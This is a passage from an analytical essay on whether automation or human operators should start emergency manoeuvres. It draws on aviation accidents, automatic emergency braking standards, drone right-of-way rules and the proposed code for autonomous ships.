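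Überlingen resembles Katy more than Tempe, even though TCAS left the manoeuvre to the crew. The Tupolev's pilots were alert, reacted quickly and had heard the right instruction, but they followed another because they trusted it more. A louder or earlier alarm would do little to help a crew in that position, but a clear rule that they had practised might have helped a great deal.

Giving the operator less power can also be dangerous, as an example from outside collision avoidance shows. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX misled MCAS, a system designed to lower the nose automatically when the aircraft was close to stalling. The aircraft wasn't stalling, but MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used two cutout switches to stop MCAS from moving the tail, adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely in Jakarta. The next day, a different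 crew in the same aircraft encountered the same fault and didn't use the switches. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The first crew were right to override an automatic manoeuvre, and would probably have died without the switches that let them do it. They had minutes to work out what was happening, whereas drivers in the steering experiment with stiff and soft wheels had about one second. An override is most valuable when the automation can keep doing the wrong thing for a long time, and least valuable when the manoeuvre is over before anyone can judge it.

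### Why accident reports can't give rates

When operators correctly overrule a machine, there is usually no accident to investigate. The first Lion Air crew's success became widely known because the same aircraft crashed a day later.

Accident investigations can make overrides look more harmful than they are, because they cover only those that end in crashes. Suppose that drivers override automatic braking 100 times, and that the braking was needless in 90 cases and necessary in 10. If five of the 10 wrong overrides lead to crashes, investigators will have five reports, all of harmful overrides. The reports won't show that drivers were right 90% of the time.

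Accident investigations also can't show how often a system fails to act, because they cover only the crashes it didn't prevent. If an automatic system prevents 990 of 1,000 potential crashes and a warning system prevents 800, investigators see 10 failures of the first and 200 of the second. If the automatic system is in far more cars, it may produce more accident reports despite failing less often. To compare the systems, investigators would need to know how many dangerous encounters each one faced, including those that ended safely, which nobody counts.

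The distance driven before the Tempe crash is better known than for most accidents. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every trip was complete. But one death is too few to give a useful rate. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from one death in about 100,000 miles to one in 22 million. Even that range is biased, because this route was chosen for the calculation only because somebody died on it.

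The NTSB report also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which may well have been better than hitting the oncoming one. The operators said they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The list doesn't show how often they or the software handled those encounters successfully.

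Near misses usually become public because the operator describes them. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said that his Tesla failed to slow for a moving train at a foggy railway crossing and that he swerved at the last moment. His account can't establish how the system behaved, but if it is accurate, he prevented a crash that the automation would have caused.

Investigators also choose which road crashes to study. The United States has tens of thousands of road deaths a year, and the NTSB investigates only a few of the crashes, favouring those that raise new safety questions. It may write a detailed report when a car with a self-driving system hits a stopped vehicle, but the same crash with an ordinary driver is usually recorded only on a police form. Counting the NTSB's reports would therefore exaggerate the share of crashes that involve automation. This bias is much smaller in aviation,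 where authorities investigate almost every fatal airliner accident, but accident reports still leave out the encounters in which a crew or a computer avoided a collision.

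## How rules and standards fix the choice in advance

The crews at Überlingen and the operator in Tempe were working with choices others had made months or years earlier. Regulators make many such choices. When they require automatic braking, or ban a button for turning it off, they partly decide whether the system or the operator will start the manoeuvre in every later emergency.

The rules differ on what happens if the operator changes nothing, whether the operator may switch the function off beforehand, whether it then comes back on by itself, and whether the operator may override it once it has started.

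| Rule | Default | Switching off | Coming back on | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners: international TCAS procedures | The crew follows the RA | Allowed in limited circumstances | Only when the crew changes the mode | Only if following the RA would endanger the aircraft |
| Cars: US standard FMVSS 127, not yet compulsory | The car warns, then brakes | No off button, except in police cars, but some driving modes may disable braking | At every start, with one off-road exception | Not specified |
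| Lorries and buses: UN Regulation 131 | The vehicle warns, then brakes | Allowed if the maker fits a switch | Automatically, at the next start at the latest | Allowed, by a deliberate action |
| Cars without driving controls: US proposal on FMVSS 135 | The car brakes | No provision for passengers | Doesn't apply | No manual brake, though passengers may be able to ask for a stop |
| Ships: international code for autonomous ships | Depends on the mode | Settled ship by ship | Settled ship by ship | The master must be able to intervene |

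In the coverage formula, the first three questions mostly affect the chance that the system is on and able to act. The fourth affects whether the manoeuvre goes ahead and whether anyone can stop it if it is wrong.

### Airliners: an instruction that outranks the controller

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately, even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. ICAO tightened these procedures after Überlingen. Once a crew reports an RA, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. This rule protects the crew from conflicting instructions only after the controller has heard the report, and at Überlingen the controller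 didn't hear it.

Unlike the FAA, ICAO makes no exception for pilots who have the other aircraft in sight. ICAO warns in its procedures that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one that caused the RA. Seeing the traffic was the most common reason pilots gave EUROCONTROL for not following an RA, so some of them may have broken ICAO's rule while doing something the FAA would have allowed.

European law requires crews to keep TCAS in the mode that gives RAs, with exceptions for certain faults, abnormal procedures and limits on the aircraft's performance. But a crew that selects TA-ONLY mode by mistake can complete the whole flight without RAs, because TCAS doesn't return to its normal mode by itself. An automatic return would help, but it would need to allow for crews with a good reason to stay in TA-ONLY.

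None of these rules requires a pilot to fly the RA manually. An autopilot that flies the RA satisfies the duty to follow it, so airlines can choose automatic initiation without a change in the law.

### Drones: who gives way to whom

The technical standards for large drones base the mode of response on the time available. The operator responds manually to the first alert, and the drone may respond automatically to a resolution advisory (RA).

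US procedures for a lost link focus on making the drone predictable. The operator programs a route or a landing in advance, and the transponder can switch to code 7400 so that controllers know the remote pilot has lost contact and can keep other traffic away. But a predictable route doesn't prevent collisions with aircraft that no controller is handling, so the drone must still be able to avoid those aircraft automatically.

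The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. That version went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December.

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way, which determines whose operator or computer has to start the manoeuvre. As Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains, drones would normally have priority over crewed aircraft. They would have to give way to a crewed aircraft that:

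- broadcasts its position electronically
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- is in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas.

A drone can pick up a broadcast position at long range and avoid the aircraft automatically. If an aircraft broadcasts nothing, its pilot has to spot the drone and turn away. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 100 knots towards a drone approaching at 50, and the pilot first notices the drone one kilometre away. At that distance, a 2-metre wingspan looks as big as a 2-millimetre object a metre away, and the two will meet in about 13 seconds. The FAA has traditionally estimated that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to recognise a threat and manoeuvre, so a pilot who notices the drone slightly later, or is looking at the instruments, has too little time.

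The rule would therefore leave some encounters to an operator who is unlikely to avoid a collision, unless the drone also carries sensors that detect aircraft that are not transmitting. It would also give pilots a strong reason to buy a transmitter, which might improve safety more than the right-of-way rule. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments dealt with right of way. Ray reports that many commenters expected confusion from rules that change from one area to the next, and that some objected to making crewed aircraft yield at all. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about portable transmitters, among other things. A later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

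### The US standard for automatic braking

Almost every new car in the United States can already brake automatically, although no rule yet requires it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which would set a much higher standard of performance and limit how drivers can turn the system off.

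The current eCFR text, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to warn the driver and then brake automatically when a collision is imminent. The system must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must not touch the target.

A warning alone couldn't meet the standard, because some of these tests require a faster reaction than an ordinary driver can manage. In one, the test car follows another at 80 kilometres an hour, as little as 12 metres behind, and the car ahead brakes at up to 0.5 g. If the test car can brake at 0.9 g, it has to start braking within about 1.5 seconds, sooner than the average driver does in an urgent takeover. In another test, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, and carmakers calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to recognise the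 pedestrian and start braking.

At higher speeds, the standard relies partly on the driver. When the car ahead is stationary, the test car must brake to a stop on its own from speeds of up to 80 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, up to 100 kilometres an hour (62 mph), the test simulates a driver braking about one second after the warning. Above 100 kilometres an hour, the system must still operate, but no test checks whether it avoids a crash. The two Fords that hit stationary cars in 2024 were travelling faster than 100 kilometres an hour.

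The standard requires the car to brake automatically but lets the manufacturer decide how long the system waits for the driver to act. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define an "imminent" collision, but it declined, saying that the ordinary meaning was clear enough. To discourage needless braking, the standard includes two false-activation tests, one using a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Passing shows that the car can ignore those particular objects, but not how often it brakes needlessly in traffic.

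Carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided the target in, for example, five of seven runs, but NHTSA refused. Suppose a car hits the target in one run out of five, and each run is independent. It would have an 85% chance of passing under the five-of-seven rule, but only a 21% chance of completing all seven runs without contact. The stricter rule can also fail good cars. A car that hits the target in one run out of 20 would complete all seven without contact only 70% of the time. A manufacturer that wants to be sure of passing may therefore set the brakes to act earlier, at the risk of more false alarms.

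### The argument over an off switch

FMVSS 127 forbids a control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking, except in police vehicles. Automatic braking may switch off as a side effect of something else, such as a low-range four-wheel-drive setting, a "tow mode" or another system that would interfere with it. Automatic braking must come back on every time the car starts, unless the driver left the car in a low-range off-road setting. The car may also disable automatic braking if it detects a fault, but must then show a warning light.

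*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA's reply to carmakers' petitions, includes their case for a switch to turn off automatic braking. They argued that it could be a nuisance or a danger on racetracks, in parades, and on cars with a kayak overhanging the windscreen. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would recognise a kayak and disable itself. That may be true in most cases, but a system that mistakes a kayak for an obstacle might not detect any need to disable itself.

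Volkswagen supplied data from Europe, where UN Regulation 152 lets manufacturers fit cars with a switch that turns off automatic braking. In more than 12 million trips by over 30,000 cars, drivers turned the braking off on fewer than 0.005% of trips (roughly 600), and only 0.2% of the cars (roughly 60) had it turned off more than ten times. Those 60 cars alone would account for about all of the 600 trips, so almost nobody else can have used the switch.

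NHTSA wasn't persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact figure, but even if Americans used the switch 100 times as often, automatic braking would be off on only about 0.5% of trips. The loss of safety could be greater than that suggests if the people who switch it off are also the most likely to crash.

Regulation 152 also requires the system to turn back on automatically, which probably matters more than the ban. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year and presses the switch once in annoyance loses protection for a single trip. If the setting stayed off, the car might have no automatic braking for the rest of the year.

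FMVSS 127 has no clause on drivers overriding automatic braking during an emergency. Its tests don't cover this either, because they require the accelerator to be fully released within half a second of the warning. Manufacturers can therefore let a hard press on the accelerator cancel the braking, as happened in Katy. A driver who can't switch the system off beforehand may still override it by accident while driving.

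### Two more years

Manufacturers must currently comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

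The agency has become less confident in the technology. In 2024 it argued that the standard was achievable because one car that cost less than the average new car had avoided contact in most test runs. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 kilometres an hour, in which the share of cars that always avoided a stationary target rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. Now it says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and that 2025 models still struggle at high speed and in poor light. It is also asking for evidence on false braking.

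Carmakers have opposed the standard since it came out. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review it in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The trade body's president had predicted that the standard would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

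Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, points out that about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while postponing the braking standard for ordinary cars.

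Its first point is weaker than it looks, because equipping a car with AEB is much easier than making it pass these tests. But the poor performance that NHTSA cites doesn't explain why the whole standard should be delayed. Making the system turn back on at every start doesn't require better radar, so NHTSA could introduce that requirement earlier. The ban on an off switch is harder to separate from the performance requirements, because drivers have more reason to want a switch while false braking remains common.

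### Lorries and buses

UN Regulation 131, which covers automatic braking in heavy vehicles in the countries that apply it, allows a switch that temporarily deactivates the system. The system must come back on automatically, at the latest when the driver next starts the vehicle, and a warning light must show while it is off. This suits vehicles that sometimes work in unusual conditions, such as on building sites, because a single deactivation can't leave them unprotected for months.

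The regulation also covers overriding, which FMVSS 127 leaves out. It lets a driver interrupt the braking with a "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. As in cars, a driver who has fainted or pressed the wrong pedal could interrupt the braking by accident.

The United States has no equivalent requirement for heavy trucks. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reports that the federal truck-safety agency had planned to issue a revised proposal in 2026. Many truckers object to the current systems because of false braking, which they say a guardrail on a bend or the shadow of an overpass can set off. NHTSA has been investigating some Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

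A truckers' association adds that liquid moving in a tanker changes how the truck has to stop, so a system that works well in cars may not suit tankers. In the inequality for deciding who should act, this raises F, the loss from a needless manoeuvre. But a collision with a fully loaded truck is also much worse, which raises L. The objection is therefore a clearer argument for better detection than for leaving the braking to the driver.

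### A car with no brake pedal

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing FMVSS 135, the standard for car brakes, so that vehicles meant only for automated driving would no longer need a brake pedal. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* gives two main reasons. Manufacturers need a legal way to sell cars without driving controls, and a passenger who pressed a pedal, deliberately or by accident, could interfere with the automated driving.

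The braking system would have to be on board, so that emergency stops don't wait for a radio signal. A design that could brake only on remote command would be illegal. The car would also have to stop within the same distance as before, measured from when the computer sends the braking command.

That measurement tests the brakes but not the decision to use them. Uber's one-second wait in Tempe would not have affected the result, because the measurement would have started only when the wait ended. Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles* reports that NHTSA is working separately on performance requirements for automated vehicles in real driving situations, and that the driverless-car industry's trade association supports the brake-pedal proposal. Until those requirements exist, the braking standard would remove the human backup without testing whether the automated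 system detects danger.

Passengers might get a button or screen command that asks the car to stop, but it would not count as part of the brakes. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing and police officials in the United States and Canada, objects to NHTSA "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should ask for a stop or how the car should respond (quoted in AAMVA, 2026). The association wants NHTSA to settle both points first, and to keep manual brakes so that emergency crews can control a car that has broken down.

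Its concern about emergency crews is well founded, because they may have minutes to use a control and can see things the car can't. A passenger would usually press a brake pedal too late to prevent a sudden collision, but could use it to stop a car that keeps doing the wrong thing, such as driving into a flooded street. A stop button could do that too, provided that the car can't override it. If the car can override the button, passengers have no protection against the car's own mistakes.

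### Ships: a master who may be ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The voluntary code sets goals, and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) approves how each ship meets them.

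A ship may change its mode of operation during a voyage. It could leave port with a crew in control, follow the coast under an operator in a remote control centre, and cross open water on its own. For each mode, designers have to define the conditions in which the ship can operate safely and a fallback for when it can no longer stay within them.

The IMO's principles require one human master to be responsible for the ship at any given time, whatever the mode. The master may be ashore, and different people may take the role during one voyage, but the master must have the means to intervene when necessary.

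This right to intervene is more realistic at sea than on the road. Two ships 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots have 12 minutes before they meet, enough time for a remote master to assess the situation, call the other ship and approve a change of course. Inattention is the more likely difficulty. After several uneventful hours, a master ashore may not notice a developing problem, particularly if they are responsible for several ships.

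The master also cannot intervene if the connection fails, so the fallback has to work without anyone's approval. Stopping may be safe in open water, but in a busy shipping lane it leaves other ships to steer around the stopped ship.
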